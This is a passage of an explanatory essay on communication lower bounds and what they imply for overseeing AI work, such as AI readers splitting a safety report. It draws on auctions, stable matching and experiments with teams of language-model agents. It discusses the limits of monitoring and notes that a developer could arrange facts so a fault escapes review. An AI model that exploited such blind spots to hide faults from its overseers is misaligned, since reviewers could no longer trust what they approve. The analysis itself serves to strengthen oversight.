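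A harder example comes from Mengel and Slivovsky (2021), in *Proof Complexity of Symbolic QBF Reasoning*. They draw a graph G whose vertices are the n input bits, and ask whether the number of edges with a one at both ends is odd or even:

IP_G(x) = sum over edges {i, j} of G, of xᵢxⱼ, modulo 2.

If the edges pair off the bits, this is ordinary inner product, and a good split keeps each pair together. But G can also be an expander, a graph in which each vertex has few edges but every group of up to half the vertices has many neighbours outside the group. Then every balanced split separates at least a fixed fraction of the pairs joined by an edge, however large the graph is. Mengel and Slivovsky prove that the edges crossing the split always include on the order of n edges that share no endpoints and have no other edges between their endpoints.

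If all the other bits are zero, the problem becomes ordinary inner product on those crossing edges, so the bounds for inner product apply, including the ones against randomised protocols. Fixing the other bits differently only swaps some zeros and ones, so the problem is hard on random inputs too. However, the proof guarantees communication of only a small fraction of n, less than 1% with ten edges per vertex.

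An overseer might well ask whether any edge has a one at both ends, but is unlikely to care about the parity of a number of edges. Suppose each vertex is an optional step in a shutdown plan, and each edge joins two steps that are dangerous together. The overseer is then asking whether the plan contains a dangerous pair. If the dangerous pairs form an expander, answering this takes on the order of n bits in the worst case under every balanced split, even if the protocol can use randomness, because setting the other bits to zero now leaves the disjointness problem on the crossing edges. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (2025) also uses expander graphs to prove a bound for all balanced cuts, and uses that bound to show the limits of circuits without NOT gates.

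These bounds assume that each piece of the input goes to only one side. If readers' assignments may overlap, questions about pairs of pages become manageable again. One can divide the thousand pages into 200 blocks of five and assign a reader to every pair of blocks, so that for any two pages, at least one reader has both. But this takes 19,900 readers with ten pages each, instead of a hundred. Finding faults that show up only when three pages are read together would take about six million readers.

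### Finding the cut

The claim that real tasks have local structure means that they can be cut into parts that need little communication with each other, and that someone can find where to cut.

Local structure may be hard to find even when it exists. *Learning and Testing Variable Partitions* (2020) considers how closely a function can be written as a sum of two parts, each depending on its own group of inputs. Finding the exact best grouping is NP-hard, even with three inputs if they can take many values, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. But this is another worst-case result, and a safety report comes with chapters and a table of contents, written by people who knew roughly what depends on what.

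The best cut may also depend on the data. Ďuriš and colleagues constructed questions that take on the order of n bits when a protocol can use only k cuts, but about log k bits when it can use k + 1. In these questions, part of the input identifies a cut that gives one party everything relevant to the answer. A coordinator who skims the report before assigning the pages could benefit in the same way.

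### Wires and subsystems

Chip designers have to solve this problem physically, because wires take up space. Thompson showed in 1979 how best-partition complexity limits a chip, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues explain the proof. Sweep a line across a rectangular chip of area A, parallel to its shorter side, until half the inputs are on each side. The shorter side is at most √A long, so at most about √A wires cross the line, and each can carry one bit per time step. If the chip finishes in T steps, at most about T√A bits have crossed, which gives

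T × √A ≥ constant × D_best(f).

A chip designer can place the inputs anywhere, so the relevant split of the inputs is the one that requires the least communication. If even that split requires a lot of communication, the chip must be large or slow.

Most real circuits have fairly cheap cuts. Around 1960, E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a regularity in how many wires leave a block of a circuit, and engineers now call it Rent's rule:

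w = t × g^p,

where g is the number of gates in the block, w is the number of wires crossing its boundary, and t is the average number of connections per gate. The exponent p would be 1 if gates were connected without regard to distance. For logic circuits it is typically between about 0.5 and 0.8, and for memory it is much lower. With t = 4 and p = 0.6, a block of a million gates has about 16,000 wires to the outside, although its gates have four million connections in all.

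If Alice and Bob each have one half of such a circuit, they can simulate it by telling each other the values on the shared wires. This takes at most 16,000 bits per time step, so simulating a few steps on one input takes far fewer bits than sending a million-gate design, though this may not hold over a billion steps.

An overseer usually wants to know whether any input could make the circuit fail. Suppose Alice's half can produce certain patterns on the shared wires, and Bob's half fails on certain patterns. Checking whether these two sets overlap is a disjointness problem, and 20 wires allow about a million patterns. Alice could send her design instead if that is shorter. Even so, verifying a system with a narrow boundary may still take a lot of communication, although simulating it takes little.

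Rent's rule also describes circuits that engineers laid out so that few wires would cross between blocks. This is good evidence that people can build large systems with few connections between parts when they have a reason to. Software engineers have a similar reason to limit calls between modules.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon made the much broader claim that most complex systems, from living cells to business firms, are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are much stronger than interactions between subsystems. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. A room's average temperature is enough to predict how it will affect the next room over a day,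 so only one number per room has to be communicated.

Simon also explained why such systems should be common. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts each, and an interruption makes whatever they are assembling fall apart. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work each time. The other assembles the whole watch in one go and, with a 1% chance of interruption per part, takes about 4,000 times as long to finish one.

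Simon gave an argument with examples but didn't measure how often it holds. He conceded that complex systems without such a structure might largely escape our observation and understanding, in which case the familiar examples are a biased sample. The building example needs little communication only when the question is about averages. An average would hide a single weak link between subsystems, such as a valve whose rating conflicts with one procedure.

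### How many phrases could flip the answer?

*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) estimated the block sensitivity of 15 language tasks, from rating movie reviews to judging whether one statement follows from another. It weighted changes to a sentence by how likely they are, because most random changes produce nonsense. A language model replaced a phrase in ten ways that suited the surrounding words, and a second model that was good at the task scored each result between −1 and 1. The variance of these scores is the phrase's sensitivity. A sentence's block sensitivity is the highest total sensitivity over all ways of dividing it into non-overlapping parts. On this scale, the parity of n random bits scores n.

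In simple text classification, most inputs scored below three. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93, because only one part could plausibly change in a way that would make the review negative. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" has three such parts and scored 1.88. Tasks that require reasoning scored higher. In one example, the premise was that Steve Jobs resigned from "the company" after Apple executives attacked him, and the models found five separate changes that would each stop it from implying that Jobs worked for Apple.

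For text classification, sensitivity levelled off as sentences got longer, but it kept rising for the reasoning tasks and parsing. The figures are slight underestimates, because Hahn and colleagues couldn't test every set of words. On 20 short reviews where they could, testing every set raised the average from 1.35 to 1.59. On the two tasks where they checked, human labels gave results that correlated closely with those from the second model's labels.

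These scores are far below parity's, which is the maximum. A high score would not have shown that a task is hard to split, because parity takes little communication. A low score may be more informative. Beals and colleagues, building on work by Nisan, proved in 2001 that if no input has more than b separate blocks of bits that could each flip the answer, then looking up at most b³ bits determines it. The lookups happen one at a time, and each may depend on earlier results. Alice and Bob can follow this procedure under any cut, because whoever holds the next bit can announce it. With b = 3, they need at most 27 bits.

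The theorem needs a plain count of the blocks on every possible input, and a low enough count would nearly settle the matter for a given question. Hahn and colleagues instead measured a weighted total on typical inputs, which can be far smaller. Suppose a sound thousand-page report becomes unsound if any page contains a fault, and a plausible rewrite of a page introduces a fault once in 10,000 times. The plain count is 1,000, since a change to any page could flip the verdict, but the weighted total is only about 0.4. A rare fault hardly affects the measured sensitivity, even though it may be the only thing the overseer is looking for.

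Sensitivity was also a better guide to the limits of older models than to difficulty in general. Across the tasks, two simple kinds of model did worse where it was higher, while RoBERTa, the strongest model in the comparison, showed no such pattern. (A fractional version of block sensitivity also comes up in the theory of debate.)

### What the two halves of a text share

Another way to look for local structure is to ask how much the first half of a text reveals about the second. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, estimated this mutual information with large language models. They compared the probability q that a model gives the second half after reading the first with the probability it gives the second half alone:

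I ≈ average of [log q(second half | first half) − log q(second half)].

For books published before 1919 and for Wikipedia articles, the result grew as a power of the text's length,

I ≈ constant × L^β,

over thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, put Chen and colleagues' exponents between about 0.57 and 0.76, depending on the model, the texts and the method. When Chen and colleagues divided texts unevenly, some exponents were as high as 0.83. They think their estimates are probably too low, because models make imperfect use of long contexts. Lufkin and colleagues' own measurements, with four newer or smaller models, gave 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers.

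Older estimates varied more. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted an experiment by Claude Shannon in which people guessed the next letter of a text, and found an exponent of about 0.5. The data covered only about a hundred letters. Estimates based on file compression were near 0.95, probably because compression programs miss much of the structure. The power law itself has held up, and *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) considers it a plausible candidate for a universal law of language.

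An exponent below 1 means that the information shared between the two halves of a text grows more slowly than the text. With β = 0.63, a text a hundred times as long has about 18 times as much shared information, so the amount per page falls by about 80%. Rent's rule has a similar form and similar exponents, although nothing suggests a common cause.

But Lufkin and colleagues found that a model's predictions keep improving each time it sees twice as much of the preceding text. Under the power law, the gain from going from C to 2C characters is proportional to C^(β−1), so with β = 0.63, each doubling helps about 23% less than the one before. The gains followed this pattern at every length they measured, with no distance beyond which earlier text became irrelevant. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, which is that whatever bears on page 40 is near page 40.

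It is tempting to read the mutual information as the number of bits that two readers must exchange. What it really limits is a writer's memory. Chen and colleagues prove that a model which continues a text from a stored summary of the first half can reproduce at most

C × (size of the summary) + log M

of the shared information, where C is a constant and M is the number of different tokens. They also tested this on books. GPT-2, whose memory grows as it reads, and a similarly sized Mamba model, whose memory has a fixed size, predicted the early parts of 4,096-token passages about equally well, but GPT-2 did better further on.

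Someone continuing a novel has to remember its characters, plot and tone, but a reader answering one question about it may need almost none of this. If Alice and Bob have identical files of n random bits, the mutual information is n, yet Bob can answer any question about the files without hearing from Alice. If their strings are independent, the mutual information is zero, yet computing their inner product still takes nearly n bits of communication. Mutual information therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the communication needed to answer a particular question.

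Shared information can even reduce the communication needed to answer a question. When Alice sends her half to Bob, she can leave out every bit that the two halves share, as with the two maintenance records.

Disjointness behaves differently because the limit on the communication it needs rises with the amount of information the two sets share. Bottesch and colleagues put that limit on the order of √(n(k+1)) bits, where k is the shared information in bits. Sets extracted from the two halves of a text can't share more information than the halves do. If the information shared by the halves grows like n^0.63, the communication needed for disjointness on typical texts grows no faster than about n^0.82, which is well below n for long enough texts.

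A safety report is probably not long enough. If the curves that Chen and colleagues fitted still hold at 500,000 words, far beyond the lengths they tested, the report's two halves share tens of thousands of bits or more. For a list of 10,000 valves, k would then exceed n, and the limit would save nothing. Most of the shared bits presumably concern the plant's name, vocabulary and general subject rather than which valves conflict, but the measurement can't separate the two kinds.

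### Local on average

The evidence that a problem can be split into parts that need little communication is strongest for circuits, where engineers count the wires and pay for each one. The evidence is moderate for text, because distant parts are related at every scale but the relation weakens steadily with distance. Neither result covers every question about a circuit or a text, and the expander example shows that a question can be hard to split even when each item interacts with only a few others.

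Writers also have to put their material in a single order. If a safety report describes equipment in one chapter and procedures in another, each chapter is easy to check for internal consistency, but comparing a valve with a procedure requires reading both. Arranging the report by valve would fix this but scatter each procedure across hundreds of pages. Readers can regroup the pages for one kind of comparison at a time, which may be enough when an overseer knows which comparisons matter.

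The faults that reach an overseer are probably less local than the text around them. The engineers responsible for a chapter have usually checked it already, and they are good at finding mistakes visible within it. A conflict between two chapters is more likely to go unnoticed, because each chapter can pass its own review.

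## What happened when such bounds were proved for auctions and matching markets?

Auctions and matching markets are useful comparisons for oversight because researchers have proved communication lower bounds for both, yet governments, hospitals and companies still run them.

In a combinatorial auction, a seller offers many items at once, and a bidder's value for one item may depend on which others they win. The seller wants the efficient allocation, the one with the highest total value to the bidders. Thirty items can form 2^30 − 1 bundles, so a bidder would have to state over a billion values to describe their preferences in full.

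Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that no auction, however well designed, can work in general with information about only a few of these bundles.

### A price for every bundle

Suppose Alice and Bob are the only bidders. Write v(S) for Alice's value for a bundle S, and suppose Bob values each bundle at exactly what Alice would lose by giving it up:

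ṽ(S) = v(everything) − v(everything except S).

Every way of dividing the items then has the same total value, so every division is efficient. Suppose Alice has another possible valuation w, with w̃ defined for Bob in the same way, and that the pair w and w̃ leads to the same conversation as v and ṽ. As in the proof about comparing files, the conversation must also be the same when Alice has v and Bob has w̃, and when Alice has w and Bob has ṽ. It ends with Alice getting some bundle S, which is efficient for v and w̃ only if S maximizes v − w, and for w and ṽ only if S minimizes v − w. So v − w is the same for all bundles, and since an empty bundle is worth nothing, v and w must be identical. Each valuation therefore needs its own conversation, and the protocol has to convey as much information as a full description of Alice's values.

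The bound holds even if the bidders are honest. It also holds if they only have to confirm that a proposed allocation is efficient.

Settling for an approximately efficient result doesn't help much. Suppose two bidders each value any bundle of fewer than half the items at 0 and any bundle of more than half at 1. Each also has a private list of the half-size bundles they value at 1. The highest possible total value is 2 if some equal split suits both bidders, and 1 otherwise. Finding such a split is the problem of the two diaries again, with each equal split as a time slot. Thirty items have about 155 million equal splits, and Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half the available value takes at least that many bits. The seller can guarantee half by auctioning everything as a single lot, but they calculate that guaranteeing any more with forty items would take 164 years of typing.

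They also found distributions of values for which the communication is exponential on average, though they don't claim that these distributions are realistic. When the two bidders' values are independent, the proof gives a much lower figure because it uses the square-root bound for independent sets. For thirty items, that figure is on the order of 12,000 bits to secure 99.5% of the expected value.

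### When one price per item is enough

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices summarise knowledge that is too extensive to send to a central planner. Nisan and Segal proved that any conversation that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it. In general, these include a separate price for every bundle, so the list of prices is as long as the knowledge it was supposed to summarise.

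The list is short when the items are substitutes, which means that raising the price of one item never makes a bidder stop wanting another. Two delivery vans are usually substitutes, but a lorry and its trailer are complements, because a bidder who can no longer afford the trailer may not want the lorry either. If all the items are substitutes for every bidder, one price per item is enough to support an efficient allocation, so thirty prices replace a billion. The seller can get close to those prices by raising the price of any item that several bidders want.

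This definition of substitutes is strict. A weaker condition requires only that each item add less value the more items a bidder already has. This also rules out complements, yet for thirty items, guaranteeing more than about 98% of the available value still takes around 155 million bits. Ruling out complements does let the seller guarantee half the value with very little communication, however many bidders there are. The seller offers the items one at a time and gives each to the bidder for whom it adds the most. With two bidders and thirty items, the bidders state only sixty numbers in total.

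Approximation greatly reduces communication when the items are identical, even if bidders want them only in large quantities. Allocating L identical items with exact efficiency requires sending about L numbers, but if any fixed percentage loss of efficiency is allowed, the number of bits grows only with log L.

### What spectrum auctions do instead

Governments were selling radio licences to phone companies well before Nisan and Segal published their theorem. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) first used the simultaneous multiple-round auction in 1994. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) describes the format in its background paper for that year's economics prize. Each licence has its own price, bidders can raise their bids on any licence in each round, and all the licences stay open until the bidding stops. Activity rules prevent bidders from simply waiting to see what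 others do. The FCC still sells spectrum over many rounds; its June 2026 auction, which had seventeen qualified bidders, took 22, according to Telecompaper's *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum*.

An auction with one price per licence works well when the licences are substitutes, but licences for neighbouring regions are often complements, because phone companies want to cover large areas. A company that needs two licences may win only one, at a price that makes sense only with both. Economists call this the exposure problem. A company may drop out early to avoid this risk, even if it would have made the best use of both licences.

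The combinatorial clock auction, which Britain adopted in 2008 and many other countries have used since, lets companies bid on packages of licences. The auctioneer announces a price for each licence, and each company names the one package it wants at those prices. When demand no longer exceeds supply, companies can submit sealed bids for further packages. Package bidding removes the exposure problem, but no company can bid on a billion packages, and the auctioneer can choose only among packages that somebody has named. The Academy adds that companies may leave out bids that are unlikely to affect what they win. Where frequencies in a region are close substitutes, companies in some of these auctions say only how much spectrum they want, and the auctioneer assigns the exact frequencies later. This reduces the communication needed, as it does when items are identical.

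Economists have tried to measure what is lost when companies can't bid on packages. Fox and Bajari (2013), in *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, studied the sale of 480 small regional licences in 1995–96. They estimated the companies' values from who won which licences, assuming that no two winners could have increased their combined value by swapping a pair. On their scale, the actual allocation scored 0.52. Giving every licence to a different company would have scored 0.17, and selling four large regional licences would have scored 0.77, which is 48% above the actual allocation.

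This loss can't be attributed to communication alone. Fox and Bajari suspect that companies tacitly divided up the market, and they note that tight budgets may also have kept winning packages small. Their scale also measures only the part of a company's value that can be predicted from recorded facts, such as population and distance. Still, the remedy they examined is informative because it needs no extra communication, since the seller already knows that neighbouring regions belong together and can draw the licences accordingly.

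How well this works depends on how much the seller knows. *License Complementarity and Package Bidding* (Xiao and Yuan, 2019) gives an example in which one company values licence A at $10 million and licence B at $2 million, the other has the opposite values, and either would gain an extra $5 million from holding both. Selling the licences separately creates $20 million of value, but selling them as a package creates only $17 million. Xiao and Yuan also simulated package bidding for part of a 2008 FCC auction. It reduced the exposure problem overall when companies could bid on either packages or single licences. But when only medium-sized packages were on offer, it made the problem worse, because companies risked winning only some of the packages they needed.

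### Stable matching

In a matching market, such as the one that assigns new doctors to hospitals, both sides have preferences. The standard model has n women and n men, each with a private ranking of everyone on the other side. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair, which is a woman and a man who would both rather be with each other than with their partners. Gale and Shapley showed in 1962 that a stable matching always exists and gave a procedure for finding one, in which one side proposes and the other holds on to the best offer so far.

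Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues (2014), in *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication*, proved that finding a stable matching between n women and n men takes on the order of n² bits, even with randomness and even if the women can confer freely with each other and the men can too. Gale and Shapley's procedure needs at most about log n times as much. The proof is a reduction from disjointness, and the connection is easiest to see in the task of checking a proposed matching. Suppose Alice knows the women's rankings and Bob knows the men's. Alice can list every couple in which the woman prefers the man to her assigned partner, and Bob can list every couple in which the man prefers the woman to his. The matching is stable exactly when no couple is on both lists. Since the rankings allow any pair of lists, this is the disjointness problem with n² − n possible couples, or about a million when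 n is 1,000.

The bound still holds for one kind of approximation, where the matching only has to share most of its couples with some stable matching. But it is a worst-case bound, and if every ranking is random, Gale and Shapley's procedure takes only on the order of n log n steps on average. *Utility-Based Communication Requirements for Stable Matching in Large Markets* (2022) points out that worst-case results can't explain why two markets of the same size might need very different amounts of communication.

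Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2020), in *Clearing Matching Markets Efficiently*, identified a structure that makes the problem easier. They consider workers and firms, and allow the workers' preferences to be anything at all. Firm j's value for worker i must have the form

u = a + ε,

where a is a score based on things that both can see, such as education and experience, and ε is the firm's individual taste, which is random and independent for each worker. The scores mustn't vary too much, and the random part must produce large values often enough for individual taste to matter.

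Each firm first sorts workers into bands by score and signals to its favourites in each band. It then announces a minimum score and raises it as good applications arrive. Workers apply only to firms that have signalled to them or whose minimum they meet, because they have almost no chance elsewhere. With high probability this produces a stable matching, using about √n bits per participant instead of about n, where n is now the total number of participants. For 10,000 participants, that is about 100 bits each instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ashlagi and colleagues also show that no protocol can do substantially better in every market of this kind. If everyone agrees on which tier each participant belongs to and preferences within a tier are random, two rounds are enough, and the communication per participant grows only as a power of log n.

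Ashlagi and colleagues call the preferences behind the n² bound contrived, but they explain that some condition like theirs is necessary, because scores that could vary without limit could encode any preferences, including the contrived ones. They base their case that real firms meet the condition on a description of how hiring works.

Real markets use similar methods. Medical students in the United States can rank only hospitals that have interviewed them, which keeps the lists short, and *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) notes that applicants in a few specialties can now send gold and silver signals of interest. Ashlagi and colleagues also cite a field experiment on an online job platform, where employers filled a 20% larger share of jobs when the platform recommended workers who were relevant, able and available. The experiment supports the idea that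 good recommendations reduce wasted applications, but it doesn't show that the resulting matches were stable.

### How much carries over to oversight

This practical success didn't refute the lower bounds. Auctions with one price per item work well when the items are substitutes but run into trouble with complements, as one would expect from the theory. Matching gets easier when firms judge workers partly on facts that both can see, and partly on individual tastes that are independent and strong enough to matter. Nisan and Segal compare their result to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting system meets a few reasonable conditions for all possible preferences. That theorem led researchers to study particular kinds of preferences instead. Nisan and Segal think anyone who proposes an auction design should have to say where it works. The same standard seems fair for oversight, because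 a coordinator needs to know specifically what structure real reports have, and whether the report at hand has it.

In one respect, auctions overstate the difficulty of communicating something like a long report. A bidder may have a billion separate values for thirty licences, one for each combination, so the data are exponentially larger than the list of things for sale. A thousand-page report, by contrast, can always be sent in full.

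The valve and the procedure resemble complementary licences, since neither page is very informative without the other. Substitutable evidence similarly resembles substitute goods, but the theorems are different. However, an auction that captures 99% of the possible value is a success, while a review can fail even if it is almost entirely correct. A thousand pages form 499,500 pairs, and readers who judge every pair correctly except the one that conflicts will have approved a dangerous plant.

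Stable matching is closer to oversight in this respect, because a single blocking pair makes a matching unstable. Ashlagi and colleagues reduced communication without allowing any blocking pairs, so it is possible to get around a lower bound without tolerating errors. But their guarantee relies on firms' individual tastes being independent, and a developer who wanted to hide a fault could make the relevant facts depend on one another.

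Participants in a market can also correct a bad outcome afterwards, a chance that a reviewer may not get. The two members of a blocking pair both want to find each other, and phone companies can merge or resell licences after an auction, as many winners of the 1995–96 sale did. If a procedure on one page exceeds a valve rating on another, the conflict goes unnoticed until someone compares the two or an operator follows the procedure.

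## How do teams of language models perform when the information is split among them?

A team of AI readers may miss a conflict between two pages of a safety report because their notes to the coordinator were too short to carry what it needed, however they were worded. It may also be that a short enough note was possible but no reader wrote it, or that the coordinator received the right note and misread it. A communication lower bound can make only the first kind of failure unavoidable. All three look the same from outside, because in each case the team had the information and still gave the wrong answer.

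Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tried to tell such failures apart. They used tasks small enough to calculate the best possible answer from any set of messages. They also recorded which facts reached the final reader, and checked whether the same model could answer when given every fact. If it couldn't, better messages alone wouldn't have helped.

### Recall, tracking and chains

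Many tasks need so few messages that no lower bound is an obstacle. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues sort tasks into three kinds, and their results on parity and on chains of lookups cover two of them. In the table, w agents split an input of N items.

| Task | Messages between agents | Time when agents work in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: find one fact among N | A fixed number | A fixed number of steps |
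| State tracking: apply N changes in order | Order w | Order N/w + log w |
| Chain of k lookups | Order k | Order k |

Splitting the input among agents can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, because one agent could do all the agents' work in turn. It can produce an answer sooner, but only if the agents send more messages as their number grows. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that if a fixed number of messages is enough for any number of agents, a single agent can do the task in a fixed number of steps.

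Recall takes little communication because every agent is given the question, so only the one that holds the answer has to reply. State tracking includes parity and harder tasks, such as following five balls through a long list of rearrangements among five bins. An agent given only the middle of the list can't determine where any ball is, but it can compute the net effect of its part, which is one of 120 possible rearrangements. The next agent can then combine that with the net effect of the following part.

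This works only if each agent has a consecutive stretch of rearrangements. If two agents hold alternate ones, neither can combine any alone, and they must exchange on the order of k bits to combine k rearrangements. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use this known result to prove that a chain of k lookups can need on the order of k messages.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Llama models, comparing them with a majority vote among eight copies that each read the whole input. In one recall test, they took a long series of essays and hid in it a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco. As the text got longer, the vote became less accurate, while a team that read the text in pieces stayed about as accurate as before. On short lists of random keys and values, the team did no better than the vote, and sometimes did worse. The researchers suggest that a worker may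 make up a value when its piece doesn't contain the key.

The chain tests used up to 500 facts about who is whose boss, teacher and so on, with 20 facts per worker and 4 to 20 links per question. A manager asked the workers for one link at a time. This generally beat the vote, by more as the chains got longer, but the vote sometimes won on chains of four links. Each round adds a chance of error, which may outweigh the benefit of shorter pieces when there are few links to follow.

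Mistakes also limit parity, where messages are no problem at all. If agents combine results in a tree with M calls to a model, and each call is independently wrong with probability ε, the final answer is right with probability

½ + ½ × (1 − 2ε)^M.

With 100 calls that are each wrong 1% of the time, this gives the same 57% as for the hundred readers who counted warnings.

In all these tests the researchers wrote the protocol in advance, so the results show only that models can carry out a good division of labour when given one. The tests didn't measure whether models can find one themselves, and Harth suspects that finding it is most of the work.

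### Probabilities that say nothing

A coordinator might ask each reader only how likely the report is to be sound. Chu and Shen use an order for a connector to show how this can fail. One agent is given the type the customer ordered, and another is given the type the warehouse delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, as in the example of the two coins. Exchanging these two facts would settle the question.

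Their larger version adds capacity and temperature ratings, which gives 64 combinations of order and product. They set aside four for development and tested three fairly small models on the other 60. Two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the third was a version of Google's Gemma 4. When the agents reported probabilities and a formula combined them, each model's team got 44 of the 60 cases right. When a fixed rule forwarded the facts to a final reader, each team got all 60 right. Of the 64 combinations, 46 are incompatible, so always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining the probabilities, without any communication.

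The probabilities from both Qwen models were exactly right, so better estimates wouldn't have helped. Chu and Shen measure what this kind of message loses with a quantity they call reporting loss. It uses logarithmic loss, which penalises a forecast by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Write Y for the true answer, S for what everyone knows, U for all the private evidence, and P for the exact probabilities that the agents would report. Then

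reporting loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

The first term is the lowest average loss achievable from the reports, and the second is the lowest achievable from the evidence itself. Their difference equals the mutual information between the answer and the evidence, given the reports and what everyone knows. For the two connectors, the difference is ln 2 nats (about 0.693), or one bit, which is all the information there was about the answer.

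The reporting loss can also be zero. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all three see the result of a shared inspection. The sensors' errors are independent, so the reports contain everything a coordinator needs:

combined log-odds = sum of the three agents' log-odds − 2 × log-odds from the shared inspection alone.

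The subtraction is needed because each agent's log-odds already reflect the inspection, so adding them would count it three times. With this formula, both Qwen models matched the best possible forecast for all 32 patterns of readings. Their average loss was 0.440, compared with 0.514 for a plain average of the probabilities and 0.560 for the sum without the subtraction.

Most real evidence probably lies between these extremes. To test this range, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code. Each bit was useless alone, but the parity of the two gave another clue about the machine. They varied the reliability of the sensors and the parity clue to produce nine settings, with reporting losses from 0 to 0.693. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for exchanging probabilities instead of facts was within 0.020 of the reporting loss in every setting.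 Three of the settings had the same best achievable loss given all the evidence, so differences in overall difficulty don't fully explain the match.

The smaller Qwen model followed the calculation less closely. Even with all the facts, it gave unusable answers in 19 of 288 cases. If those answers receive the full penalty, exchanging probabilities scored better than exchanging facts in six of the nine settings. Someone who saw only the final scores could have concluded that sending facts is a bad strategy.

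Reporting loss is specific to one kind of message, while a communication lower bound applies to every kind. A high reporting loss is therefore a reason to ask readers for the facts behind their verdicts instead of the verdicts themselves.

### Asking first

Chu and Shen's lookup task presents the index problem as a repair manual. One agent has a table with a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another agent knows which code has come up. In the main test, their messages could total at most 64 tokens.

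When a simple rule sent as many rows as would fit, both Qwen models answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the second agent named the code first, they answered all 100 correctly. They also scored 100 with or without that message when all the agents knew the code from the start, so the improvement came from learning the question.

The index bound requires a one-way message about as long as the table, but it didn't make the 26 mistakes unavoidable. The messages listed every row with its own label, which takes 460 tokens for a table of 64 rows. Writing the same table in hexadecimal, with one digit for every four rows, takes at most 33 tokens including the code. In that format, the larger Qwen model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly from a one-way message.

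A table of 1,024 rows comes closer to the bound. It takes about 240 tokens in hexadecimal, so only part of it fits into 64 tokens, and the model answered 18 of 25 cases. Even here, it isn't clear that the bound forced the seven failures. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry almost 17 bits, so 64 tokens could in principle carry about a thousand bits, but the model would have to interpret such a dense code.

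The model already had some trouble reading hexadecimal. When the limit was 256 tokens and the entire table of 1,024 rows got through, it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, with two confident mistakes and one tie. Chu and Shen then repeated the test with identical prompts and eight times the allowance for reasoning, and the model answered all 25 correctly. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few cases, but the rerun shows that a model can receive a complete message and still fail to read it correctly.

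Asking first also produced 25 correct answers out of 25 and delivered only 28 tokens. But it took about eight times as much computation as the one-way message with the smaller reasoning allowance, because several agents had to work out what to send. Communication complexity counts only the 28 tokens, but the cost of running the models also includes this computation.

### Facts that nobody sends

When agents choose what to send, they often leave out information they had room to send. In the one-way lookup task, the simple rule sent seven rows, which included the requested row in 29 of 100 cases. The larger Qwen model, which was advised to pick at most five rows, delivered the requested row in 19 cases, and the smaller model did so in 10.

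In the connector task, agents that took turns within the 64-token limit got 53 of 60 cases right with the larger Qwen model and 50 with the smaller. Chu and Shen found that in all 17 errors, at least one necessary fact never reached the reader. The experiment's rules contributed to these omissions because they advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have taken only 19 of its 21 tokens. When the same agents chose their facts independently, with 32 tokens each, they got every case right.

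Asking first helps only if the agent sends the error code, and Gemma left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending nothing. It answered 35 cases correctly, compared with 37 for the simple one-way rule. It was right in all 16 cases where both the code and the matching row reached the reader.

Teams using the smaller Qwen model rarely dropped the code, but when they did, the final reader seldom detected that it was missing. In the tests where agents took turns, these teams made 18 mistakes across all the message limits, all in cases where the code never reached the reader. In 17 of them, the reader gave its wrong answer with complete certainty. An overseer could catch such failures by requiring the reader to name the facts its answer depends on.

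Human groups have a similar weakness. Psychologists have found since the 1980s that groups spend more time discussing what everyone already knows than what only one member knows, so they fail to reach the right decision when it depends on pooling their information. HiddenBench, a benchmark by Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), gives teams of language models problems that require this pooling. According to Chu and Shen's summary, teams got 30.1% right across 15 models, while a single agent with all the information got 80.7%.

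That gap of 50 percentage points is the largest in favour of a single reader among these studies, but it isn't evidence of high communication complexity. All the facts fit into one agent's prompt, and Chu and Shen note that results improve when agents disclose the facts in an organised way. At least part of the gap therefore comes from how the agents discuss the problem. The single agent is wrong in about one case in five, and those errors have nothing to do with communication.

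### When a divided team beats one reader

On small problems, a single reader with all the facts is hard to beat. On long ones, the single reader may lose track. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide what goes wrong into three kinds of noise. Task noise is what even perfect notes on the separate pieces would lose. Aggregator noise is what the coordinator loses in combining perfect notes, and model noise is what the workers lose by writing imperfect ones. If each is written as the fraction of the score that survives, the three multiply:

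team's score / ideal score = task × aggregator × model.

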